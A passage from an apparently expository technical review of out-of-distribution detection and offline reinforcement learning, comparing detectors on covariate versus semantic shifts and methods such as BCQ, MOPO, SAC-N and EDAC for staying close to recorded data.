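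Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most collections of unseen classes, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers in its training. It was also less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. On pictures of the same ten classes with a changed appearance, such as blurred or noisy ones, its accuracy was over 10% lower. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training the network to give low-confidence predictions on such a wide range of pictures.

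## Changed appearance versus changed meaning as a reason to stop

Outlier exposure made a network less confident about unfamiliar things, but also made it worse at recognising blurred pictures of things it had been trained to recognise. These inputs need different treatment because "dog" is still the right label for a blurred dog, but a classifier for cats and dogs has no right label for an airplane.

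Write $p(x)$ for how often each input occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that its correct label is $y$. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the labelling rule doesn't:

$$p_{\text{test}}(x) \ne p_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x).$$

In a semantic shift, some inputs have a correct label outside the set that the classifier learned:

$$y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}}.$$

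*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures that has to work at night, which is a covariate shift. A cartoon dog is also a covariate shift for a classifier trained on photographs. So is a scan from another hospital, if the contrast differs but the correct diagnosis does not. An animal of an unknown species is a semantic shift for a classifier that names species, but a covariate shift for one that only separates animals from vehicles, because "animal" is still the correct label.

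New kinds of things usually look different, so a semantic shift tends to change $p(x)$ as well. A high novelty score therefore doesn't show which kind of shift has occurred.

Some changes of appearance fit neither definition well. If ink completely covers a mole in a photograph, the mole is still either malignant or benign, and the classifier can output either label. But a covered malignant mole and a covered benign one can produce identical pictures, so no rule that uses only the picture can label both correctly.

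### Should a changed appearance ever stop the system?

One view is that a model should learn to handle every change of appearance and refuse only new meanings. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, describe the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shifts (changes of meaning) and robust to covariate shifts (changes of appearance). *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) builds in this view by defining the task as estimating the probability that an input's true label is missing from the training labels.

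The best argument for this view is that a correct answer exists and the model may well know it. A car that stopped recognising pedestrians whenever it rained would need better training rather than a better way of refusing. Mixing the two shifts also makes refusals less useful. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the right response depends on the kind of shift, since an operator might discard corrupted data but retrain the model on a new kind of thing. If rain and unknown vehicles set off the same alarm, the operator still has to find out which one caused it.

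Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that this view is inadequate for high-risk uses. A change of appearance can hide, distort or remove the evidence that a diagnosis depends on, which makes the task ill-posed even though the set of labels is the same. The model may still be highly confident, and it may even be right, but only by coincidence, which is no reason to trust it. They add that privacy rules and the cost of collecting medical images make it impractical to train on every artefact a hospital might produce. They accept that changes of appearance range from harmless to disabling, with no agreed boundary between the two.

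### Red ink and black ink

In their main experiment, Anthony and colleagues tested whether detectors can find such artefacts. They trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using about 25,000 pictures without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then ran 40 detection methods, in 3,795 configurations, on pictures that did contain ink or colour charts. Because skin lesions are reddish-brown, the researchers compared artefacts of a similar colour, such as red ink, with artefacts of other colours.

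Most methods detected black ink less well than red ink, even though black ink looks less like anything in the training pictures. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

The table gives AUROC for two types of network. "Other ink" is green, purple or black.

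| Score | VGG16, red ink | VGG16, other ink | ViT, red ink | ViT, other ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.800 | 0.524 | 0.795 | 0.694 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.837 | 0.621 | 0.822 | 0.703 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.601 | 0.598 | 0.692 | 0.691 |
| Ensemble (averaged confidence) | 0.657 | 0.651 | 0.755 | 0.726 |

The distance scores were clearly better than confidence at detecting red ink, but lost most or all of that advantage on the other colours. Across the ink and chart tests with a third type of network, methods that use a network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points when the colour was unlike a lesion's, compared with 1.5 for methods based on confidence.

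Only 22 pictures had red ink alone, so the ink results rest on a small sample. The colour charts provide better evidence, with more than 900 pictures in lesion-like colours. Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts digitally, and most methods still did worse on colours unlike a lesion's. In another test, they added small squares to chest X-rays. With networks trained on ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect.

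They attribute this to Mahalanobis distance being measured in standard deviations, which gives little weight to features that already vary widely. The features that responded to an artefact's colour tended to vary widely, so even a large colour change added little to the score. Removing five colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap for several methods, but finding those directions required examples of the artefacts. Varying the colours during training didn't reliably help.

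Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on pictures with purple ink and by 9 on those with black ink, so failing to detect these artefacts matters. The diagnosis may still have been possible, though, because ink beside a lesion can leave the lesion in plain view. The experiment didn't test whether doctors could still make it. Better training, as the opposing view recommends, might let a network handle these pictures, but until then the existing network still needs to refuse them.

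### Tests that accept cartoon dogs

Tests of out-of-distribution detectors differ on whether a changed appearance is a reason to stop. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes, as something a detector should flag, so refusing a cartoon dog counts as a success. A full-spectrum test counts the same refusal as a mistake. In such a test, as Guglielmo and Masana (2026) describe in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, pictures of known classes with a changed appearance count as familiar, and the detector must separate them, along with ordinary pictures, from unseen classes.

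Detectors do much worse on full-spectrum tests. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) compares ten detectors on both kinds of test, using five collections of unseen classes. The full-spectrum version adds cartoons and other renditions, corrupted pictures and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs to the familiar images. With features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, the best detector's average AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.774. The average for the energy score detector fell from 0.806 to 0.665. The average for SHE, which compares features with patterns stored from the training data, fell from 0.811 to 0.544, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

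The hardest collection, SSB-hard, contains 980 classes similar to those in ImageNet. At a cut-off that accepted 95% of the acceptable pictures, every detector also accepted at least 80% of the SSB-hard pictures. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.392 on this collection, which is worse than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.863 on textures, which look very different from ordinary photographs of objects.

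Jaziri and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any score that reduces an input to a single number gives the same results for some pair of different distributions. For example, suppose a score measures distance from the centre of a plane, where the horizontal direction represents appearance and the vertical direction represents meaning. A cartoon dog at (3, 0) and a new species at (0, 3) both score 3, so no cut-off can accept one and refuse the other. The proof doesn't rule out a detector that does well on full-spectrum tests, because a score that measured only the vertical direction would separate the two, though that direction is hard to find in advance.

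Words may help distinguish changed meaning from changed appearance. ClusterMine uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. It starts with about 79,000 dictionary words and groups similar training pictures together. The word that best fits each group becomes a "positive" word, and all the others are negative. A new picture counts as familiar if it matches the positive words much better than the negative ones, so a cartoon dog can pass because it still matches "dog". When Adaloglou and colleagues replaced the ordinary ImageNet pictures with ImageNet-R, the average AUROC fell only from 0.946 to 0.908. With corrupted pictures it fell to 0.889. But CLIP was trained on a huge collection of internet pictures, which probably included cartoons.

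A test can also keep the source of the pictures the same and change only their meaning. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes 655 unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet's own validation set. The best of 21 detectors had an AUROC of 0.842 on them, compared with 0.958 on ImageNet-O, an older collection from outside that set. This suggests that detectors do well on other tests partly because of differences in how the pictures were collected, although the new pictures may also be harder.

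Full-spectrum tests also have a weakness, because they penalise a refusal even when the classifier would have been wrong. In an experiment with 200 ImageNet classes, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias* reports that an ordinary classifier correctly labelled 94% of normal pictures but only 45% of the cartoons and other renditions in ImageNet-R. A detector that accepted all of these renditions would do well on the familiar half of the test, even though the classifier mislabelled more than half of them.

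### When the weather changes everything

In a full-spectrum test, only the known classes change appearance, but fog affects known and unknown things alike. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same corruption to both, using 15 kinds, including weather, blur and noise, each at its highest severity. The table gives average AUROC with ImageNet as the familiar data.

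| Detector | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| ODIN (confidence after a slight change to the picture) | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.910 | 0.507 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.759 | 0.378 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.806 | 0.263 |
| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 |

Relative Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how unusual an input is in general, was the best of the older methods in the table on clean pictures but no better than guessing on corrupted ones. The other two distance scores did much worse than guessing. All three compare new pictures with statistics from clean training data.

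For example, suppose a single feature averages 2 for known classes and 10 for unfamiliar things, and fog lowers it by 20 in every picture, to −18 and −10. Known classes are now 20 units from the stored average of 2, while unfamiliar things are only 12 away, so the known classes look more unusual. Reversing the score would help in fog but make it useless on a clear day.

DART, Lee and colleagues' method, avoids stored statistics by adapting to the pictures it receives:

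1. It uses confidence to divide the first batch into pictures that are probably familiar and pictures that probably aren't, then averages the features of each group.
2. It scores each picture in the next batch by its distances $d_F$ and $d_U$ from the familiar and unfamiliar averages: $\dfrac{d_U}{d_F + d_U}$. A higher score means more familiar.
3. It divides the new batch according to these scores, leaves out extreme cases and moves both averages part of the way towards the new groups.

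DART repeats the last two steps for every batch. It combines scores from several layers of the network. It also regularly divides the inputs by confidence again and compares the new groups with its averages, to check whether the two groups have swapped places.

On a clear day, a picture with a feature value of 4 is 2 units from the familiar average and 6 from the unfamiliar one, which gives a score of 0.75. In the fog its value is −16. Once the averages have moved to −18 and −10, the score is 0.75 again.

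The recovery was uneven. DART's AUROC was 0.994 on corrupted textures but 0.666 on corrupted pictures from ImageNet-O, barely above the next-best method's 0.658. When the familiar data were the smaller CIFAR-100 photographs, another method that adapts during testing had a higher average AUROC under corruption than DART (0.836 versus 0.777). DART also depends on unfamiliar pictures resembling one another. Its AUROC fell to 0.681 when Lee and colleagues mixed all five unfamiliar collections, though they consider such a mixture unlikely in practice. In the main tests, half of each batch was unfamiliar. Very unbalanced batches can distort the averages, but with a modified start DART remained reliable when only 1% of the pictures were unfamiliar.

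Like URejectron, DART needs a group of unlabelled test inputs, so it can't judge a single picture on its own. Its results also measure only whether it can tell known classes from unknown ones in the fog, not whether the classifier labels the known ones correctly.

### What disagreement makes of each shift

Under ambiguity-based deferral, a change in appearance makes the learner stop only if it makes the surviving hypotheses disagree. Suppose two rules fit a set of dog and cat photographs, one based on the animal's shape and the other on the texture of its fur. In light fog that blurs neither shape nor texture, both rules still give "dog" for a dog, and the learner answers. A cartoon dog drawn in flat colours has the right shape but no fur texture, so the rules may disagree. If they do, the learner asks for the label, which eliminates the texture rule, and it can then label other cartoons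 by shape. A novelty rule with a fixed cut-off would keep refusing them.

This behaviour satisfies the first view, but it depends on having the right hypotheses. Real networks may respond to fog in different ways that have nothing to do with dogs, so an ensemble of them could disagree about pictures that any one of them would label correctly.

Deferral has no built-in response to a new meaning. For example, both rules may label a fox "dog" because it has roughly a dog's shape and fur, and since they agree, the system doesn't defer.

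The mole covered in ink is difficult for a different reason, because the ink hides the features the rules use. One rule might examine the mole's border and another its colour, but with only ink visible, both may answer "benign". If they disagree and the learner asks for the label, the answer won't help with the next covered mole. If two identical pictures had different correct labels, no rule that gives each picture a fixed label could fit both, and the version space would be empty.

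Rules that give probabilities could survive, but they might all agree that a covered mole is as likely to be malignant as any other mole. If that probability is 5%, they give the mole a 95% chance of being benign, so a confidence threshold could also let the picture through. A novelty rule could stop it if its distance measure is sensitive to the ink.

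## Learning to act from recorded data

A classifier gets its inputs from outside, so it encounters an ink-covered mole only if someone photographs one. A system that chooses actions can create unfamiliar cases itself, because it compares possible actions, including ones nobody has tried, and picks the one it rates highest.

Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, usually works by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the system can't try actions itself and learns only from a fixed set of recordings of how people or other programs acted. This suits hospitals and makers of self-driving cars, which have good reasons not to experiment. Each record contains a situation $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ that followed and the next situation $s'$. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The support of the data is the set of situations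 and actions that the recordings cover.

A system that learns to act from recorded data usually has nobody to ask, and a robot in mid-stride can't just stop, so a cautious learner holds back by choosing another action. Some methods avoid actions unlike the recorded ones, as a novelty rule would. Others avoid actions whose consequences are in doubt, often because several models disagree about them.

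### Why untested actions look good

The learner estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action. This is the total reward it can expect after taking $a$ in situation $s$ and acting well from then on, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Standard methods repeatedly move $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The maximum covers every possible next action, whether or not anyone recorded it. Suppose a car can brake or swerve. The recordings contain thousands of cases of braking, which has a value of 5. Swerving is really worth 3, but no recording shows it, so its estimate depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Say the estimate is 4 too high or 4 too low with equal probability. If it is −1, the learner brakes and gets 5. If it is 7, the learner swerves and gets 3. On average the learner expects 6 and gets 4, even though the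 errors in the estimate average zero. With ten untested actions like this, the chance that at least one looks like a 7 is 99.9%. (Reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the measure it maximises, involves a similar selection of errors.)

An offline learner can't correct the estimate by swerving and seeing what happens, as a learner that could experiment would. The target formula also spreads the error, because the value of any situation that leads to this one is now based on 7 instead of 5.

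Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two copies of a standard algorithm on the same data at the same time. One copy controlled the robot and collected the data, while the other only learned from it. The second copy did worse in every trial. In another test, the algorithm received a million recorded steps from an expert policy. It soon preferred actions that the expert didn't take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

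### Staying close to recorded actions

The simplest remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the recordings contain for that situation. If $B$ is the set of recorded pairs, the target becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in B} Q(s', a').$$

Fujimoto and colleagues give a two-room example of the error this prevents. In room 0, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and leads to room 1. In room 1, action 0 earns nothing but leads back to room 0. The recordings contain only these two steps, which are the best choice in each room. An older method estimates an action's value from recorded examples of the same action in similar situations. It has one example of each action, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it values action 1 at about 5.3 and action 0 at about 4.7 in both rooms. It therefore chooses action 1 in both, although that action earns nothing in room 1. The restricted maximum considers only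 action 0 in room 1, because that is the only action recorded there.

In a finite environment without randomness, a single recording shows exactly what an action does in a given state. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in such an environment, a policy's estimated value is certain to be correct, whatever the rewards, only if the policy keeps to recorded pairs of state and action. If the recordings are complete sequences, the restricted method finds the best policy that keeps to those pairs. That policy does at least as well as the one that made the recordings, and can do better by joining the start of one sequence to the end of another.

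Real robots almost never meet exactly the same situation twice, so the practical version, BCQ, accepts actions that resemble recorded ones:

1. Train a generative model to produce actions like those recorded in a given situation.
2. In a new situation, draw $n$ candidate actions from this model.
3. Let a second network shift each candidate by at most $\Phi$ to raise its estimated value.
4. Take the candidate with the highest estimated value.

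With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, BCQ imitates the recordings. As both numbers grow, it approaches ordinary unconstrained learning. The limit $\Phi$ therefore works much like a novelty cut-off. On expert recordings, performance fell as Fujimoto and colleagues increased $\Phi$.

BCQ also makes some use of disagreement. It trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate when computing targets, which discourages actions that lead to situations where the two estimates differ.

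A method can stay close to the data without copying the mistakes in it. One set of recordings came from an expert policy that acted at random 30% of the time, with noise added to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed that policy, while plain imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly.

BEAR, another method, constrains the policy's whole distribution of actions. Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that BEAR looks for the policy with the highest estimated value among those whose actions lie in the support of the data. It can't compute the support exactly, so it draws some actions $a$ from the policy and some actions $b$ from the recordings, then compares the two samples:

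$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')].$$

Here $k$ measures how similar two actions are. The result is near zero if the policy's actions resemble the recorded ones as much as the actions within each group resemble one another. BEAR penalises the policy for differences above a small threshold.

This approximation can fail when the recordings are narrow. Wu and colleagues trained BEAR on human demonstrations with a simulated robotic hand. BEAR's performance peaked early and then fell, sometimes back to its starting level, while its value estimates rose far above the rewards it received.

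UWAC keeps BEAR's constraint but gives less weight to uncertain targets. It runs the value network 100 times with random parts switched off, which takes less computation than an ensemble, and divides each squared training error by the variance of the target across those runs. When trained on demonstrations of twirling a pen, UWAC scored 65.0 and BEAR scored −1.0, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

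UWAC's gains on simulated walking robots held up less well when retested. Wu and colleagues reported a score of 134.7 on one Hopper dataset. An, Moon and colleagues reran the method on a corrected version of that dataset for *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), and it scored 54.8. Over 18 walking datasets, UWAC averaged 50.8, slightly below BEAR's 52.4.

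### Charging a price for doubt

A support constraint rules out an unfamiliar action even if its consequences are easy to predict. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, instead let the policy leave the data at a price. MOPO first learns a model of the environment, then trains the policy mostly inside that model:

1. Train seven networks to predict the next situation and the reward. Each also predicts the standard deviation of its own errors. Keep the five that are most accurate on recordings they didn't train on.
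2. Start from a recorded situation and simulate a few steps, using one of the five networks at random for each step.
3. Subtract a penalty from every simulated reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a).$$

4. Train the policy on a mixture of simulated and recorded steps.

$u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model may be, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty for that error. Suppose a familiar action earns 5 with $u = 0.1$, and an unfamiliar one appears to earn 7 with $u = 1$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the penalised rewards are 4.9 and 6, so the policy takes the unfamiliar action. If $\lambda$ is 5, they are 4.5 and 2, so it takes the familiar one.

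If $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised total never exceeds the total it would really earn. Yu and colleagues use this to prove that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

where $V$ is the true expected total and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ adds up the (discounted) values of $u$ along $\pi$'s simulated path. The policy behind the recordings has a small $\epsilon_u$, so MOPO should do at least about as well as that policy. It can do much better if a better policy exists in places where the model is accurate.

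The $u$ that MOPO uses in practice lacks this guarantee. It is the largest standard deviation that any of the five networks gives for its own prediction, so in the terms of the coin example it measures doubt within a hypothesis, not disagreement between hypotheses. Yu and colleagues compared it with a penalty based on how far the networks' predictions differ. On two standard datasets, the results were almost the same. On two tasks that required leaving the data, MOPO's penalty worked better, with average rewards of 4,017 against 3,577 on one and 2,531 against 2,256 on the other. Without any penalty, the averages on these tasks were −981 and 19, so using a penalty mattered much more than which of the two was used.

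MOReL, developed at about the same time, ends its simulation as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold. Suppose the route to a reward of 10 includes two steps with $u = 1$. With $\lambda = 2$, MOPO subtracts 4 from the reward and still takes the route. With a threshold of 0.5, MOReL's simulation stops at the first of these steps, so the policy never reaches the reward.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a soft penalty should have an advantage because a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. The scores that Wu and colleagues collected don't clearly support this. MOReL did better on all eight datasets for two of the robots, and MOPO did better on all four for the third. The figures come from separate papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of the result.

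### Taking the lowest of many estimates

An and colleagues apply disagreement directly to the value estimates, without a model of the environment. Their first method, SAC-N, trains $N$ value networks from different random starting weights. Leaving out a small bonus for varied actions, every network learns from the same target:

$$r + \gamma \min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s', a').$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the policy, which learns to choose actions whose lowest estimate is high.

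Recorded actions give the networks common targets, so their estimates for those actions stay close together. Estimates for other actions spread out, and the lowest falls further below the average. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest is typically about 0.6 standard deviations below the average with two networks, 1.5 with ten and 3.0 with 500. Suppose every network's estimate for braking is 5, while the estimates for swerving average 7 with a standard deviation of 2. With two networks, the lowest estimate for swerving is typically just under 6, which is still higher than 5, so the car swerves. With ten networks, it is typically about 4, so the car brakes.

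In most ensembles, adding networks only makes the measure of disagreement more precise. In SAC-N it also makes the learner more pessimistic, so $N$ has to be large enough for that pessimism to outweigh the errors on untested actions.

Taking the minimum still allows some unfamiliar actions. If the estimates for swerving ranged from 8 to 12, even the lowest would beat braking, and SAC-N would swerve even though no recording shows a swerve. BCQ would exclude swerving. The two rules differed in the same way on the desert tank.

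SAC-N uses the minimum of its networks' value estimates, and it sometimes needs hundreds of networks because their estimates can change in the same direction as an action moves away from the recorded one. Suppose two networks both estimate that a recorded action is worth 5. If both estimates rise by 2 when the action changes by one unit, the minimum is 7. If one rises by 2 and the other falls by 2, the minimum is 3.

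The second method, EDAC, therefore trains the networks to have different slopes. If $g_j$ is the direction in which network $j$'s estimate rises fastest at a recorded action, with its length set to 1, EDAC adds this penalty to the training objective:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq j} g_i \cdot g_j.$$

The networks can still agree on the recorded action itself, but they now disagree about its neighbours.

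An and colleagues show that if the slopes are spread evenly over all directions, their variance is the same in every direction. For an action with $d$ components, the standard deviation of the estimates at a small distance $k$ from the recorded action is then about $k/\sqrt{d}$. The penalty depends only on distance, so penalizing disagreement again acts as a novelty rule, much as functions of limited slope led to the radius $1/L$.

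Simply rewarding the networks for giving different values didn't work when An and colleagues tried it on expert recordings of a walking robot. The networks disagreed about recorded actions almost as much as about random ones, and the resulting policies scored at most 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC.

### From four networks to 500

An earlier test had suggested that disagreement was a poor way to detect unfamiliar actions. Fujimoto and colleagues gave a learner a million expert steps on Hopper and trained its policy solely to choose actions on which an ensemble of value networks agreed. If agreement were a perfect sign that an action was familiar, this policy would have copied the expert. It strayed from the expert's actions with both four and ten networks and performed worse than BCQ, although its value estimates stayed stable. Fujimoto and colleagues thought that a much larger ensemble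 might work but would require a lot of computation.

An and colleagues later found ensembles that worked on the same robot. The table gives scores on five kinds of Hopper recordings, with the number of SAC-N networks in brackets. "Medium" recordings come from a policy about a third as good as the expert. "Replay" recordings contain everything a policy did while it was learning.

| Recordings | SAC-N | EDAC, 50 networks | The same 50 without the slope penalty |
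|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 110.3 (500) | 110.1 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 100.3 (500) | 101.6 | 7.3 |
| Medium and expert | 110.1 (200) | 110.7 | 46.9 |
| Medium replay | 101.8 (200) | 101.0 | 100.9 |
| Full replay | 102.9 (200) | 105.4 | 105.6 |

Fifty ordinary networks failed on expert recordings, so the earlier failure with ten isn't surprising, although the two tests trained their policies differently. On the replay recordings, the slope penalty made almost no difference, and An and colleagues report that SAC-N needed at most five networks. A policy that is still learning tries more varied actions than a fixed one, so its recordings leave fewer gaps for the networks to fill in the same wrong way.

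Too much diversity also hurts performance. When An and colleagues raised $\eta$ from 1 to 5, the score on the medium replay recordings fell from 101.0 to 20.6.

They also ran the older methods on the same data. The first three columns below show average scores for three simulated robots, and the last covers all 18 datasets.

| Method | Expert | Medium | Medium replay | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
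| Plain imitation | 102.7 | 56.1 | 24.8 | 49.9 |
| BCQ | 101.7 | 59.3 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| BEAR | 80.7 | 52.6 | 36.4 | 52.4 |
| UWAC | 104.7 | 54.1 | 32.4 | 50.8 |
| MOReL | 50.5 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 65.1 |
| SAC-N | 107.6 | 85.2 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| EDAC | 110.7 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 85.2 |

BCQ was only 9 points behind EDAC on expert recordings, where a learner has little to gain by taking unrecorded actions, but 27 points behind on medium recordings. An and colleagues also measured how far each policy's actions were from the recorded ones. SAC-N and EDAC used a wider range of actions than CQL, which lowers the estimated value of all unrecorded actions.

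Very small datasets remained difficult. On 25 human demonstrations of the pen task, SAC-N scored 9.5, plain imitation scored 25.8, and EDAC scored 52.1.

### Tasks that require leaving the data

In those tests, the learner had the same goal as the policy that produced the recordings, but Yu and colleagues also tested learners on a different goal. They took recordings of a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learning to run, then recalculated the rewards so that jumping while running earned more. Under the new rewards, the best recorded episode scored 1,809, while MOPO scored 4,017 and BEAR scored 17.

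They did the same with a four-legged "ant". The recordings show it learning to run straight ahead, and the new rewards favour running at an angle. Yu and colleagues increased the angle until MOPO failed:

| Angle | Average recorded episode | Best recorded episode | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 867 | 2,312 | 2,531 |
| 45° | 1,106 | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| 60° | 847 | 1,954 | 841 |
| 90° | −902 | 839 | −503 |

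At 30 degrees, MOPO did better than every recorded episode. At 45 degrees it still did well, but not as well as the best recorded episode, and at 60 and 90 degrees it did much worse than that episode.

At the two largest angles, MOPO did about as well as the average recorded episode, or better, which roughly matches the theory's guarantee. The penalty didn't make it fall back on the best behaviour it had seen. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,104 at 60 degrees, so some runs could have gone very badly even though the average was close to that of the recordings.

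### Coverage depends on the hypotheses

The usual way to measure whether recordings cover a policy is to compare how often each visits every situation and action. If $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the frequency under policy $\pi$ and $\rho(s,a)$ is the frequency in the recordings, the measure is

$$C_\infty = \sup_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}.$$

This is infinite if the policy ever does something that the recordings never show, even if the result is easy to predict.

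Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, replace this ratio with a measure that depends on which models of the environment the designer considers plausible. Their method, CPPO, uses a version space of such models:

1. The designer supplies a set $M$ of candidate models.
2. The learner finds the model that fits the recordings best, and keeps every model that makes similar predictions on the recorded situations and actions.
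3. It rates each policy by its expected total under the least favourable of the remaining models.
4. It chooses the policy with the highest rating.

If the true model is in $M$, it very probably survives step 2. If it does, no policy's rating exceeds its true value. The chosen policy has the highest rating, so its true value is at least the rating of any other policy $\pi$. Its true value can therefore be lower than $\pi$'s by at most the amount that the ratings underestimate $\pi$. The recordings don't need to contain information about all the other policies.

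How much the ratings underestimate $\pi$ depends on whether models that fit the recordings also predict $\pi$'s results well. Uehara and Sun measure this with

$$C^\dagger = \sup_{P \in M} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P, P^*)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P, P^*)^2\big]},$$

where $P^*$ is the true model and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions of the next situation. With $n$ records, the possible shortfall is proportional to $\sqrt{C^\dagger/n}$, apart from factors that depend on the size of $M$, the discount and the permitted chance of failure.

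For example, suppose a drug cures a patient with probability $\theta x$, where $x$ is a dose from 0 to 1 and $\theta$ is an unknown number from 0 to 1. All the recorded patients took a dose of 0.5, and the policy $\pi$ would give everyone a dose of 1. Nobody in the recordings took that dose, so $C_\infty$ is infinite. But if a model's $\theta$ is wrong by $\Delta$, its predicted cure rate is wrong by $0.5\Delta$ at the recorded dose and by $\Delta$ at the full dose. This gives

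$$C^\dagger = \frac{\Delta^2}{(0.5\Delta)^2} = 4.$$

In terms of this bound, learning about the full dose from half doses takes four times as many patients as testing it directly.

Combinations work the same way. Suppose half the recorded patients took only drug A and half took only drug B, and the designer assumes that the cure rates add when the drugs are combined. Then $C^\dagger$ is again 4 for a policy that gives both drugs, although no recorded patient took both.

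The designer could keep the same recordings but add a model in which the single drug works as before up to a dose of 0.8 and never works above it. With the correct $\theta$, this model predicts the recorded results exactly, so the denominator is zero and $C^\dagger$ becomes infinite. CPPO would then rate the full dose by this model and avoid it. If $M$ contains every possible model of a finite environment, $C^\dagger$ equals $C_\infty$, just as disagreement became the strictest novelty rule when every labelling counted.

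CPPO's guarantee fails if the true model isn't in $M$. Finding the worst case among many models is also hard, so Uehara and Sun offer a version that samples likely models instead. This version's guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the models the designer considered likely.

### Combining the two

Recent methods use both kinds of caution. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train two policies separately. One comes from reinforcement learning with ten value networks, and the other imitates the recordings. At every step, each policy proposes an action, $a_{RL}$ or $a_{BC}$. The system takes $a_{RL}$ if

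$$Q_{\text{med}}(s, a_{RL}) - f\, \sigma_Q(s, a_{RL}) \ge Q_{\text{med}}(s, a_{BC}),$$

and otherwise imitates. Here $Q_{\text{med}}$ is the median of the ten estimates and $\sigma_Q$ is their standard deviation. The factor $f$ sets the amount of caution. It is higher if all the recordings earned similar rewards, which suggests that they show a narrow range of behaviour.

In two large mazes, a reinforcement learning policy and an imitation policy each scored 0 alone, but switching between them scored 41 and 50. Reinforcement learning can join pieces of different recordings into a new route, and imitation can take over where the value networks disagree. Another method, which its designers tuned for each type of maze, scored 77 and 71.

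Switching between imitation and reinforcement learning failed on the expert recordings of Hopper. It scored 37.8, while imitation alone scored 110.6 and reinforcement learning alone scored 5.3. Neggatu and colleagues observed that the narrow data had made the value networks overconfident, so they disagreed too little outside the data for their disagreement to be an adequate warning. A separate novelty check on the proposed action might have helped, because it wouldn't have relied on the same networks.

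Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, begin with a novelty check but don't penalise every action that fails it. Their method, DOSER, trains one generative model on the recorded actions and another on the recorded situations. An action counts as unfamiliar if the first model can't accurately remove noise added to it. DOSER then treats unfamiliar actions as follows:

1. A third network predicts the situation that the action would lead to.
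2. If that situation is also unfamiliar, DOSER pushes the action's value towards the lowest possible total.
3. It does the same if the situation is familiar but worth less than the one that the best familiar action would lead to.
4. If the situation is familiar and worth at least as much, DOSER gives the action a bonus equal to the difference.

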